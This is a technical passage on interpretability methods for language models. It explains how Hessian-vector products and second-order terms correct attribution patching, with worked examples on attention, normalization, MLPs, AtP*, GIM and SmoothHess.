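The first product couples a component that feeds the query with one that feeds a key. Suppose a later head attends to two positions, and the query and key are single numbers. The first position has value 1 and a score equal to the query times the key. The second has value 0 and score 0. The head's output therefore equals its attention weight on the first position, and we use this weight as the metric. Upstream head A doubles the query, and upstream head B doubles the key.

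| Run | Query | Key | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5622 |
| A patched | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6225 |
| B patched | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6225 |
| Both patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7311 |

Each patch alone raises the output by 0.0603, but together they raise it by 0.1689, so the interaction is +0.0483. The cross-term is +0.0596, the sum of +0.0615 from the product of query and key and −0.0019 from the curvature of the softmax. The first-order estimates add up to 0.1231. Adding the self-curvature terms and the cross-term gives 0.1808, which is about a quarter as far from the true joint effect as the first-order sum.

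If both heads had written to the query instead, each raising it by 0.5, the score would have been linear in their patches. The cross-term would have been only −0.0019, all of it from the softmax. The cross-term therefore depends on which input of the later head each component feeds and how strongly.

The second product arises when one component changes where a head attends and another changes what it copies from there. If component V raises the value at the first position from 1 to 2, its cross-term with A is 0.0615, and the exact interaction is 0.0603. Two components that change only values do not interact in this head, because with fixed attention weights its output is linear in the values. Zhang and Wang make the same distinction and note that it fails for the whole attention block once queries or keys vary. Since the output depends on the query, key and value together, A, B and V also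 have a three-way interaction of 0.0483, which no cross-term can represent.

The softmax also couples positions because its weights sum to one, so lowering one score raises the weights on all the other positions. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output unchanged, because the weight moves to the other position with the same value, but removing both changes the output. They call this attention self-repair and report finding it across all the inputs and language models they tested.

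They also prove that the gradient at an attention score is nearly zero in this situation. The gradient depends on the difference between the benefit of attending to that position and the average benefit of attending to the others, weighted by the attention they receive. If every position with substantial weight is equally useful, that difference is close to zero.

A version with finite scores makes it possible to calculate the cross-term. Let the scores be 4, 4 and 0, and let each patch lower one of the first two by 8. Either patch alone lowers the output by only 0.009, but both together lower it by 0.956, an interaction of −0.938. The cross-term is −0.285, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the size of the interaction. It is too small because the curvature near the clean run is small compared with the curvature further along the path from the clean scores to the patched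 ones. The cross-term is still nearly four times the sum of the two first-order estimates, −0.072.

### Cross-term or self-curvature

Whether a product gives a cross-term or self-curvature depends on what the experimenter counts as a component. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input X = 3 feeds both a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Replacing X with 0 changes the product by −180, but the first-order estimate is −360 because it includes the full effect through both the query and the key.

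If we treat X as a single component, the missing +180 is half of its self-curvature. If we treat the query and the key as separate components, removing either one changes the product by −180, and so does removing both. The estimate for each single removal is exact, but the two estimates sum to −360, so the same +180 is the cross-term between the query and the key.

We therefore cannot remove second-order error by choosing a different set of components. The interactions among a layer's heads appear as cross-terms when each head is a separate component, and as part of the layer's self-curvature when the whole layer is one component.

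### Normalization

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by their root mean square. In both, the curvature comes from the division. The divisor depends on everything written to the stream at that position, so normalization can couple any two earlier components that write there, even in unrelated directions.

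Suppose the stream has length 10 and patching one head shortens it to 8. A second patch adds 1 along a direction that the next layer reads, and barely changes the length. Once the stream is divided by its length, the second patch adds about 1/10 to the reading in the clean run and about 1/8 when the first head is already patched. The interaction is the difference, about 0.025, and it occurs even if the first head writes nothing in the direction being read.

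Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization scales up what the remaining components wrote to it. Edin and colleagues also call this self-repair, and credit the finding to earlier work by Rushing and Nanda.

The gradient approximates this division poorly when a patch is large relative to the stream. Kramár and colleagues report Nanda's observation that the clean and patched activations of a large component often have similar lengths but point in different directions. In the extreme case of two equally long vectors at right angles, the patched length equals the clean length, but extrapolating linearly from the clean end gives a patched length of zero. Nanda recommends holding the divisor fixed during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help most for patches to the residual stream, but leave the test to future work.

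### MLP layers

In an MLP layer with a smooth activation function f, two components interact if they both change the input z of the same neuron. The neuron's contribution to their cross-term is the product of f″(z), the rates at which the two components change z, and the gradient at the neuron's output.

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia, has a second derivative of about 0.80 at z = 0. The second derivative falls to zero at z = ±1.41, is slightly negative beyond that, and approaches zero again for large inputs. Two patches that each raise z from 0 by 0.5 have a cross-term of 0.20 in the neuron's output and an interaction of 0.15. The same patches at z = 4 have almost no interaction, because GELU is nearly straight there. A neuron's curvature therefore depends heavily on the clean prompt. For ReLU, the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the cross-term is uninformative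 about that layer.

Many newer models use gated MLPs, which compute two numbers for each neuron, pass one of them (the gating number) through the activation function, and multiply the result by the other. Among the models that Zhang and Wang tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 use the SwiGLU version and Gemma 2 uses GeGLU. Because of the multiplication, a component that changes the gating number interacts with one that changes the other number. Two components that change only the gating number interact through the curvature of the activation function, while two that change only the other number do not interact in that neuron.

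The first-order estimate for a single patch depends on whether the component is the neuron's input or its output. Replacing the input z with its contrasting value z′ gives the same run as replacing the output f(z) with f(z′), but the estimate approximates f only when the input is patched. Kramár and colleagues patch outputs for this reason.

### The final softmax

The last source of curvature is the metric itself. The difference between two logits is linear in the logits, so it adds no interactions beyond those that arise earlier. The log-probability of an answer is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary, and that logarithm is curved. Its contribution to the cross-term is

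−Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j),

where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the rates at which the two patches change each token's logit, and the covariance weights each token by the probability that the model gives it on the clean run. Components that promote the same likely tokens therefore get a negative contribution: once one of them has raised the answer's probability, less remains for the other to add.

If the answer has probability 0.5, and each of two patches adds 0.5 to its logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the logit difference has no interaction. But the log-probability has a cross-term of −0.0625 and an interaction of −0.0583.

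Kramár and colleagues point out that the linearity of the logit difference may favour attribution patching. They use the log-probability anyway, because a logit difference requires choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and that choice may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible.

Zhang and Wang compared metrics on 128 neuron inputs in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error of the first-order estimate was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference, and 40.9% for the log-probability. Zhang and Wang attribute extra curvature to the final softmax, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap and the error for the logit difference, which involves no final softmax, is nearly as large as for the log-probability. Most of the error in this layer must come from sources other than the softmax, since the error for the raw logit is about four-fifths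 of that for the log-probability.

### Local and network curvature

One correction that takes little compute uses only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang tested this on neuron inputs by adding ½f″(z)δ² to the first-order estimate. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from f″(z) by a factor of 2 to 66, and the correlation between them was 0.04. The corrected estimates had errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

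They conclude that the dominant error comes from the downstream network and not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. The formula they give has a simpler problem, though. It predicts a change in the neuron's output, whereas the error to be corrected is a change in the metric. With h = f(z) for the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) f′(z)².

The local curvature must be multiplied by dM/dh, the gradient at the neuron's output, but the tested correction omits this factor. Suppose two neurons both have f″(z) = 0.5 and δ = 1, but their gradients are 0.02 and −0.02. The correction adds 0.25 to both estimates, while the correct local contributions are 0.005 and −0.005. The correlation with f″(z) can therefore be low even when the local nonlinearity causes most of the error.

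Another of their results suggests that linearizing the activation function is often a large source of error. The median first-order error was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Exactly patching a neuron's input has the same effect as exactly patching its output, so the main difference is whether the estimate has to linearize the activation function.

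The conclusion is much safer for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so all the curvature lies further downstream. Cross-terms between heads also arise downstream and can't be determined from either head alone. Adding up the curvature layer by layer is also incomplete, because a patch reaches later layers through the components in between as well. Zhang and Wang offer such a sum only as a heuristic, since it ignores the mixed derivatives.

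### What AtP* and GIM change

Two earlier methods correct the gradient calculation at particular operations. Zhang and Wang describe both as using only local curvature, but neither method computes f″(z), and the two methods have different aims.

AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues, looks for false negatives, which are components with a large patching effect but a small attribution score. An experimenter can expose false positives by running exact patching on the top-ranked components, but would never check a component that ranks too low.

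Its first change, the QK fix, applies to patches on queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights exactly, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the earlier example of a score rising from −6 to 2, it replaces the estimated rise of 0.02 in the attention weight with the true rise of 0.88. Changing one key leaves the other positions' weights in the same proportions to one another, and using this shortcut, the fix can cover all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes.

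The fix does not account for interactions. For the query and key patches in the table above, it gives exactly 0.0603 each, but these add up to 0.1206 instead of 0.1689. It also still treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.7 through one later layer, which the gradient estimates as −0.98. The true total is 0.3, but the estimate is 0.02. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results with a small rescaling. In a 12-layer model, the component's score would rise from 0.02 to about 0.11. This makes the component easier to find, but the score has no sign and contains no second derivative.

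GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, is the method of Edin and colleagues. It aims to score edges by their importance when many of them change together, and it makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, doubling the temperature makes the product of weights that determines the gradient 6.6 times larger, so redundant positions no longer hide each other completely.
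- It holds the divisor in normalization fixed, which removes that coupling from the calculation.
- It halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the multiplication in a gated MLP.

For the product in the earlier example, halving the gradient estimate is exact only when X is replaced with zero. If X falls from 3 to 0, half of −360 is −180, which is the correct change. If X falls only to 2, the product changes by −100, but the ordinary gradient estimate is −120 and the halved estimate is −60. The second-order expansion gives exactly −100.

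The halved gradient also measures something different from single-component patching. Removing only the query changes the product by −180, while the halved gradient assigns the query −90, its share of the joint effect. A method meant to divide up joint effects can do that well and still do worse than ordinary attribution patching on single components, as GIM mostly does in Zhang and Wang's tests.

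| Source of curvature | AtP* | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Query times key | Exact for one patched query or key | Gradient halved |
| Softmax over scores | Exact for one patched query or key | Higher temperature |
| Attention weight times value | Ordinary gradient | Gradient halved |
| Normalization | Ordinary gradient | Divisor held fixed |
| Product in a gated MLP | Ordinary gradient | Gradient halved |
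| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Final softmax | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

Neither method produces a separate number for each pair. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature adjustment by testing which techniques best approximated removing several attention scores at once, rather than deriving it from the Hessian. They modified first-order gradients because they thought higher-order ones would take too much memory and computation.

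## Computing cross-terms with Hessian-vector products

The Hessian has an entry for every ordered pair of gates, so it has 20,736 entries for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without computing the full matrix. Depending on the vector, the result can give one component's cross-terms, the total second-order correction for a set of components, or rough estimates of the self-curvatures.

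### Pearlmutter's method

Let G be the Hessian in the gates at the clean run, and let z be a vector with one number for each of the n gates. Entry k of the product Gz is

(Gz)_k = Σ_j G_kj z_j.

Suppose we start from the clean run and open all the gates at once, each at its own speed z_j, so that t = rz. Gate j then changes the slope in gate k at the rate G_kj z_j, and these contributions add up to (Gz)_k. The product is therefore the rate at which the whole gradient changes in one direction:

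Gz = d/dr ∇F(rz) at r = 0.

The simplest way to estimate this rate is to compute the gradient at r = 0 and at a small value such as r = 0.001, then divide the difference by 0.001. This takes only two gradient calculations, but the step size is hard to choose, because a large step adds error from third-order terms and a tiny step makes the two gradients so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference.

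Barak Pearlmutter removed the step size in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994). Backpropagation is a sequence of simple operations with known derivatives, so we can compute each number's derivative with respect to r alongside the number itself. This adds a few operations for each original one, so the product takes about as much computation as another gradient, however many gates there are. The result is exact apart from rounding. Pearlmutter developed the method for a network's weights, but it works for any inputs, including gates.

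The earlier example F(t) = tanh(0.5 + 0.3 t_1 + 0.4 t_2) is small enough to compute by hand. With z = (1, 0), only gate 1 opens.

| Calculation | Value at the clean run | Rate of change as gate 1 opens |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 + 0.3 t_1 + 0.4 t_2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| F = tanh(x) | 0.46212 | 0.23593 |
| Slope of the tanh, 1 − F² | 0.78645 | −0.21806 |
| g_1 = 0.3(1 − F²) | 0.23593 | −0.06542 |
| g_2 = 0.4(1 − F²) | 0.31458 | −0.08722 |

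The last two rates, the self-curvature G_11 and the cross-term G_12, make up the product Gz. G_12 matches the −0.0872 found earlier by direct differentiation.

### Forward and reverse mode

Forward mode carries rates of change from the inputs towards the output, as in the last column of the table. Reverse mode is backpropagation. The table shows forward mode applied to a gradient computed with reverse mode, which is called forward over reverse.

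The alternative, reverse over reverse, uses backpropagation twice. Once we have the gradient, we can backpropagate from g_1 because it also depends on the gates. In the example, g_1 has a slope of −0.277 in F, F has a slope of 0.786 in x, and x has slopes of 0.3 and 0.4 in the two gates. Multiplying the slopes along each path gives −0.0654 and −0.0872 again. For a general vector z, we backpropagate from the single number z · g, whose gradient is Gz.

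Zhang and Wang use reverse over reverse, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes. With `create_graph=True`, PyTorch records the first backward pass so that it can differentiate it. The intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass must stay in memory. Forward over reverse doesn't need a record of the backward pass, so a single product usually takes less memory. But its simplest form repeats both passes for every new vector, while reverse over reverse can reuse its saved record and run only one more backward pass per vector.

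Software support also differs. Reverse over reverse needs every operation's backward step to be differentiable, while forward over reverse needs a forward-mode rule for every operation in both passes. JAX lets users combine the two modes freely. PyTorch has forward-mode rules for many but not all operations.

Fused attention kernels, which carry out all the steps of attention in one hand-written operation, can cause problems for both methods because they often include code for only the first derivative. The usual fix is to run attention as separate operations, which PyTorch users call eager attention. Zhang and colleagues used eager attention with 32-bit arithmetic for their across-prompt experiments. Zhang and Wang also kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere.

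### Gates in code

For a language model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and contrasting prompts, and save every component's activation on each.
2. Create a vector t of n zeros and tell the software to track gradients through it.
3. Run the clean prompt again with a gate at every component. All the gates are at 0, so the metric keeps its clean value, but the software records how it depends on t.
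4. Differentiate the metric with respect to t, and keep the record of this calculation. The result is g, the list of all n attribution scores.
5. Choose a component i and differentiate g_i with respect to t. The result is row i of G, with G_ii in position i and i's cross-terms everywhere else.

In pseudocode, where `current` is the component's activation in the gated run:

```
t = zeros(n)                       # track gradients through t

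def gate(i, current):
    if patch == "shift":
        return current + t[i] * (contrast[i] - clean[i])
    if patch == "overwrite":
        return current + t[i] * (contrast[i] - current)

F     = metric(run(clean_prompt, gate))
g     = gradient(F, t)             # n attribution scores; keep the graph
row_i = gradient(g[i], t)          # row i of G; keep the graph
Gz    = gradient(dot(g, z), t)     # product with any other vector z
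```

The two gate formulas differ only in what they subtract from the contrasting activation. A shift gate subtracts the saved clean activation, which is constant, while an overwrite gate subtracts the current run's activation, which depends on the upstream gates. These two activations are equal at the clean run, so both formulas give the same attribution scores. Checking the scores against Nanda's formula therefore will not detect code that uses the wrong kind of gate.

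Detaching a value, so that the software treats it as a constant, can cause a similar error. If we detach `current` inside the parentheses of the overwrite formula, fully opening the gates still overwrites the activations correctly, but the second derivatives are those of a shift patch. We can test the code on the earlier linear chain, in which component i passes its activation to component j. The code should return a cross-term of 0 for shift gates and −1 for overwrite gates.

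Existing patching tools can supply the gates. In graphpatch, a library for patching PyTorch models, the AddPatch operation adds a vector to an activation and lets gradients flow into that vector. Its documentation describes optimising the vector with gradient descent. Setting the vector to t_i δ_i makes AddPatch a shift gate.

Gates also keep the Hessian small. A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 entries at each token position, so the matrix of second derivatives for two heads at one position has 4,096 entries. With a scalar gate on each head, the second derivative with respect to the two gates is a single number, which already includes the dot products with δ_i and δ_j by the chain rule.

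We can use one gate per head, covering every position, which gives 144 gates for GPT-2 small. For the Mary-and-John prompts, we could instead give each head a separate gate at each of the five positions where the activations differ, for a total of 720. With one gate per head, the head's self-curvature includes the cross-terms between its own positions. Separate gates let us see these cross-terms individually, but there are five times as many rows.

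One Hessian-vector product can handle a batch of prompts. Each prompt gets its own copy of the gates, and the metrics are summed over the batch. Differentiating the sum of the scores g_i over the batch then gives row i for each prompt separately, because the prompts don't affect one another. If the prompts instead share one set of gates and F is their average metric, the same calculation gives cross-terms averaged over the batch. This takes less storage, but positive and negative cross-terms from different prompts can cancel.

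### One row per product

Consider three components with attribution scores g = (3, 2, 1) and this Hessian:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1** | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| **Gate 2** | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Gate 3** | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Suppose the metric has no terms above second order, so the second-order estimates are exact. Patching component 1 alone changes the metric by 3 + ½(2) = 4. Patching component 2 alone changes it by 2.5, and patching component 3 alone does not change it.

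With z = (1, 0, 0), the product is (2, −4, 1), the whole first row. In general, let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then

(G e_i)_k = Σ_j G_kj (e_i)_j = G_ki = G_ik.

The last step uses the symmetry of the Hessian. One Hessian-vector product therefore gives component i's cross-terms with all the other components. One further backward pass from g_i computes this whole row, just as one backward pass from F computes all n attribution scores.

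We can therefore compute the entire Hessian with n products. Each cross-term appears in two rows, so we can check the code by comparing the two copies. For the cross-terms alone, n − 1 products are enough. In the example, the products with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) already contain the cross-terms −4, 1 and 3, and a third product would add only the self-curvature of component 3.

All the cross-terms among n components can be computed with n Hessian-vector products (HVPs), one per component. To find component i's self-curvature, Zhang and Wang take the dot product of δ_i with the metric's gradient at i, then differentiate the result with respect to i's own activation. Differentiating the same dot product with respect to component k's activation gives H_ki δ_i, and the dot product of that vector with δ_k is the cross-term G_ik. A single backward pass gives H_ki δ_i for every k. Zhang and Wang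 write that measuring the off-diagonal terms "would require O(n²) HVPs", but that would be true only if we kept one cross-term from each product and discarded the rest.

Even for attention heads, the number of products is much smaller than the number of pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 144 Hessian-vector products cover all 10,296 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and needs 1,024 products to cover 523,776 pairs.

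For neurons, even n products may be too many. A single MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, so computing its full Hessian, which has about 206 million entries, would take 14,336 products per prompt. An experimenter can still compute selected rows. In GPT-2 small, for example, the rows for the ten heads with the highest attribution scores cover 1,385 pairs. These include pairs in which only one head has a high score but leave out pairs in which neither does.

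If a component has the same activation on both prompts, its shift gate has no effect, so its whole row is known to be zero without computing it. This shortcut works only for shift gates.

### Totals for sets of components

To find the second-order correction for patching a set S jointly, let z be 1 for every component in S and 0 for the rest. Call this vector 1_S. Adding up the entries of G 1_S that belong to S gives

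1_Sᵀ G 1_S = Σ G_ii + 2 Σ G_ij,

where the first sum runs over the components in S and the second over its pairs. Half of this number is the total second-order correction in the earlier expansion for a set. One product is enough, whether S contains two components or ten thousand.

For S = {1, 2} in the three-component example, z = (1, 1, 0) and the product is (−2, −3, 4). The first two entries sum to −5, and the correction is half of that, −2.5. The attribution scores alone give an estimated joint effect of 3 + 2 = 5, and the correction lowers it to 2.5.

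The third entry, the sum of component 3's cross-terms with components 1 and 2, predicts how much component 3's attribution score will change once those two are patched. The score should rise from 1 to 5. The effect of patching component 3 should then be 5 + ½(−2) = 4, although its effect in the clean run is 0. More generally, g + G 1_S predicts every component's attribution score after S has been patched, without running the patched model.

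One product also gives the sum of all cross-terms between two groups of components, A and B, that don't overlap. It equals the sum of the entries of G 1_A that belong to B. For GPT-2 small, one product would give the sum of all 3,068 cross-terms between the indirect-object circuit and the remaining heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction with overwrite patches, so comparing this sum with their result would require overwrite gates.

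Grouping heads by layer gives a coarse picture of interactions across the whole model. GPT-2 small needs 12 Hessian-vector products, one per layer, each using a vector with ones for that layer's heads and zeros elsewhere. These products give the sum of each head's cross-terms with the heads in each layer. Adding these sums over the heads in a second layer gives the total for each of the 66 pairs of layers. A total can be small even when individual cross-terms are large, because terms of opposite sign cancel.

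A set total also mixes cross-terms with self-curvature. This is what we need to correct the sum of the attribution scores. But suppose we have already measured the separate effects exactly, and now want to estimate the joint effect by adding the cross-terms. The measured effects already include self-curvature, so we have to remove it from the set total:

Σ G_ij = ½ (1_Sᵀ G 1_S − Σ G_ii).

When S contains all three components in the example, 1_Sᵀ G 1_S = 1, and the self-curvatures also add up to 1. The cross-terms −4, 1 and 3 therefore sum to zero, and the joint effect, 6.5, equals the sum of the separate effects.

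### Row sums and self-curvature

It is tempting to read a correction for each component from the individual entries of one joint product. With z = (1, 1, 1), the product is (−1, 0, 2), while the self-curvatures are 2, 1 and −2. The entries are row sums:

(G 1_S)_i = G_ii + Σ_{j in S, j ≠ i} G_ij.

In our example, using half of each row sum as a correction makes the estimate for every component worse, or leaves it unchanged.

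| Component | Attribution score | With half the self-curvature | With half the row sum | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The scores corrected by half the row sum still add up to 6.5, the correct joint effect, because this correction splits each cross-term equally, as in the earlier tanh example.

The error can grow with the number of components. In the earlier example with 100 equal components feeding a tanh, each component's attribution score is about 0.3% too high. Adding half the self-curvature removes nearly all of this excess. Half the row sum is 100 times as large, because all 100 entries in a row are equal, so adding it instead leaves the estimate 32% too low.

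Zhang and Wang define the correction for a component as half its self-curvature, and the calculation in their main text agrees with that definition. But an appendix describes the per-component corrections as "coordinate projections" of one joint product. If that product uses all the patch directions together, its coordinates are row sums, which include cross-terms as well as self-curvature.

Other details in the paper support both readings. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes for every head they correct, which suggests a separate product for each head. They also recommend correcting only the heads flagged as unreliable, which would save little computation if one product corrected them all. They find that the correction removes most of the error for single heads, which also fits self-curvature better, because row sums could do this only if the cross-terms were small or mostly cancelled.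 For edges, the connections between components, however, they report correcting all 32,491 in GPT-2 on 100 examples in 5.8 seconds, far too fast for a separate product per edge. They describe the edge scores in their circuit benchmark as exact and isolated, so they may have used different calculations in different experiments. The paper names a code repository, but searches did not find it, so it is still unknown which calculation the released code performs.

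### Random signs for the diagonal

A product with e_i gives only one self-curvature, G_ii, so finding all of them exactly this way takes n products. A single product with a vector of random signs gives a rough estimate of every self-curvature. Zhang and colleagues use this method, which they credit to a 2007 paper by Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad, to learn which heads attribution patching is likely to misestimate.

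Set each entry of z to +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip, compute Gz, and multiply entry i by z_i. Since z_i² = 1, the result is

z_i (Gz)_i = G_ii + Σ_{j ≠ i} G_ij z_i z_j.

Each product z_i z_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the cross-terms average to zero and the mean is G_ii. They still add noise to any one estimate. The terms in the sum are uncorrelated, and each has variance G_ij², so averaging over R independent sign vectors, or probes, gives

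variance = (1/R) Σ_{j ≠ i} G_ij².

The three-component example has only four sign patterns to consider, because reversing every sign leaves the estimates unchanged.

| z | Gz | Estimates of (G_11, G_22, G_33) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 2) | (−1, 0, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | (−3, −6, 6) | (−3, −6, −6) |
| (1, −1, 1) | (7, −2, −4) | (7, 2, −4) |
| (1, −1, −1) | (5, −8, 0) | (5, 8, 0) |

The averages are 2, 1 and −2, the same as the self-curvatures. The estimates for component 1 have a variance of (−4)² + 1² = 17, so a single random probe is typically off by about 4, while the self-curvature is 2. Averaging 68 probes would reduce that error to 0.5. The first pattern in the table is the all-ones vector, so each row sum is one of these noisy estimates.

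Zhang and colleagues checked the variance formula on ten indirect-object prompts with Qwen3-8B, using 41 settings that varied the number of heads and probes. The observed mean squared error ranged from 0.945 to 1.042 times the prediction, with a median of 1.003. The formula holds algebraically for any Hessian, so the agreement is mainly evidence that the code computes the products correctly.

The errors in the estimates for two different components i and k have covariance G_ik²/R, so strongly interacting components tend to have errors in the same direction. Averaging estimates over a group of such components removes less noise than it would if the errors were independent.

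Whether probes save computation depends on how large the cross-terms are compared with the self-curvature. The standard error equals the self-curvature itself when R is the square of the ratio

√(Σ_{j ≠ i} G_ij²) / |G_ii|.

Reaching that point takes four probes if the ratio is 2, but about 6,000 if it is 77, the median that Zhang and colleagues found for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. Finding all 1,152 rows exactly would take much less computation than running 6,000 probes.

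Zhang and colleagues used only eight probes per calibration prompt. At a ratio of 77, the noise in the average of eight probes is about 27 times the self-curvature. Their method learns from the absolute size of these averages, which for a typical head would mostly reflect its cross-terms. This size may still help identify heads with large errors if heads that interact strongly also tend to have strong self-curvature.

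The noise can itself be useful for finding interactions. The average of (Gz)_i² over random signs is

G_ii² + Σ_{j ≠ i} G_ij²,

the sum of the squared entries in row i. In the three-component example, the averages are 21, 26 and 14, so component 2 has the largest row. For a row with many cross-terms of similar size, eight probes estimate this sum with a typical error of about 50%. That is accurate enough to distinguish strongly interacting components from weakly interacting ones, and to choose which rows to compute exactly. Unlike a ranking by attribution score, this selection can find a component whose score is zero but whose cross-terms are large.

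## Large interventions and averaging the curvature

A patch moves an activation a finite distance, but the cross-term uses only derivatives taken at the clean run. In the tanh example the patches were small, and the cross-term came within about 3% of the interaction. With larger patches, the cross-term can be far too large, be far too small or have the wrong sign.

### Overshoot

Multiply both patches in the tanh example by ten:

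F(t) = tanh(0.5 + 3 t_1 + 4 t_2).

The metric is 0.4621 on the clean run, 0.9982 with component 1 patched, 0.9998 with component 2 patched, and 1.0000 with both. Either patch alone brings the tanh close to 1, so the other adds almost nothing, and the interaction is −0.536. The cross-term is proportional to the product of the two patch sizes, so it is now −8.72, 100 times its earlier value. The four-run formula cannot give an interaction that large, because each tanh is between −1 and 1, which keeps the result between −4 and 4.

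The estimate of the joint effect is just as bad. The true value is 0.538, the first-order estimate is 5.51, and adding all the second-order terms gives −12.30. The correction is much larger than the error it should remove because the curvature is strong at the clean run and soon fades, but the second-order estimate uses the clean-run curvature for the whole patch. The mixed derivative exceeds 1 in magnitude only in a triangle at the clean corner, which covers about 13% of the unit square.

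Adding more Taylor terms makes the estimate worse. The third-order terms change the estimated interaction from −8.72 to −32.5. The Taylor series of tanh around 0.5 converges only for shifts smaller than about 1.65, the distance from 0.5 to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh is infinite. The original patches shifted the input by 0.7 in total, but the larger patches shift it by 7. Zhang and Wang give the same explanation for why a single second-order correction increased the error for the attention heads of Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, and why a third-order expansion also failed.

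### Saturation and thresholds

If we instead start from the run with both components patched and restore their clean activations, the interaction is still −0.536, but the cross-term is −0.00003 because the input to the tanh is now 7.5, where the curve is almost flat. This estimate is 18,000 times too small, whereas the estimate from the clean run was 16 times too large. Restoring either component alone changes the metric by less than 0.002, while restoring both lowers it by 0.538, a drop that cannot be predicted from the derivatives at the starting run.

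This is saturation, where the slope and the curvature are both close to zero although the effect is real. Saturation also affects single components. In the earlier example of an attention weight rising by 0.88, adding half the self-curvature raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) give an example in which every run is saturated. They trained a network on exclusive or, so its output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is flat at all four combinations of the features, so the Hessian is zero at each of them, even though the output depends entirely on how the features combine.

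A gradient can be zero without saturation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) considers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and patched models' output distributions. This metric is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. The second derivatives are generally not zero. The cross-term at the clean run is exactly Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j), where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are again the rates at which the patches change the logits. Second-order terms are therefore most useful for metrics like this one, where the first-order estimate contains no information.

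Thresholds cause a different error, because the sign of an interaction can depend on how far the patches move the input. For example, a logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 around an input of 0, might have a clean input of −10.

| Each patch adds | Cross-term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.002 | +0.887 |
| 20 | +0.018 | −1.000 |

Two patches of 7 cross the threshold only when combined, but a patch of 20 crosses it alone, so the second patch is redundant. The cross-term is small and positive in both cases because, near the clean run, the function only curves upwards.

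### Networks made of straight pieces

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist, so averaging it over many nearby points doesn't help. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, smooth the function first and differentiate afterwards. Their smoothed function is

h(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ. An extension of a result called Stein's lemma then gives its Hessian from gradients of the original network:

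∇²h(x) = E[Σ⁻¹ ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ].

We estimate the right-hand side by drawing random displacements ε, computing the gradient at each displaced point, multiplying the two as in the formula, and averaging. Averaging the resulting matrix with its transpose makes it symmetric. For a single ReLU with a clean input of 0 and noise of standard deviation 1, the gradient is 1 when ε is positive and 0 when it is negative. The average of ε times the gradient is 0.399. It is nonzero because the gradient differs on the two sides of the kink, even though the second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

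The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the inverse square of the permitted error. Scalar gates therefore also reduce the number of samples needed, because they keep the number of inputs small.

As a simpler remedy, Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape, and differentiate the result. Torop and colleagues object that smoothing each neuron separately gives little control over how much weight each nearby point gets. They trained a small network to memorize a function whose mixed derivative is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four, at every level of smoothing except the very lowest. The SoftPlus version reached 2.5 only over a narrow range of settings. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Torop and colleagues used the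 smoothed gradient and Hessian to predict a class logit at points a distance of 1 from the input. The squared error was 0.12, against 0.25 for SoftPlus derivatives and 0.49 for the smoothed gradient alone.

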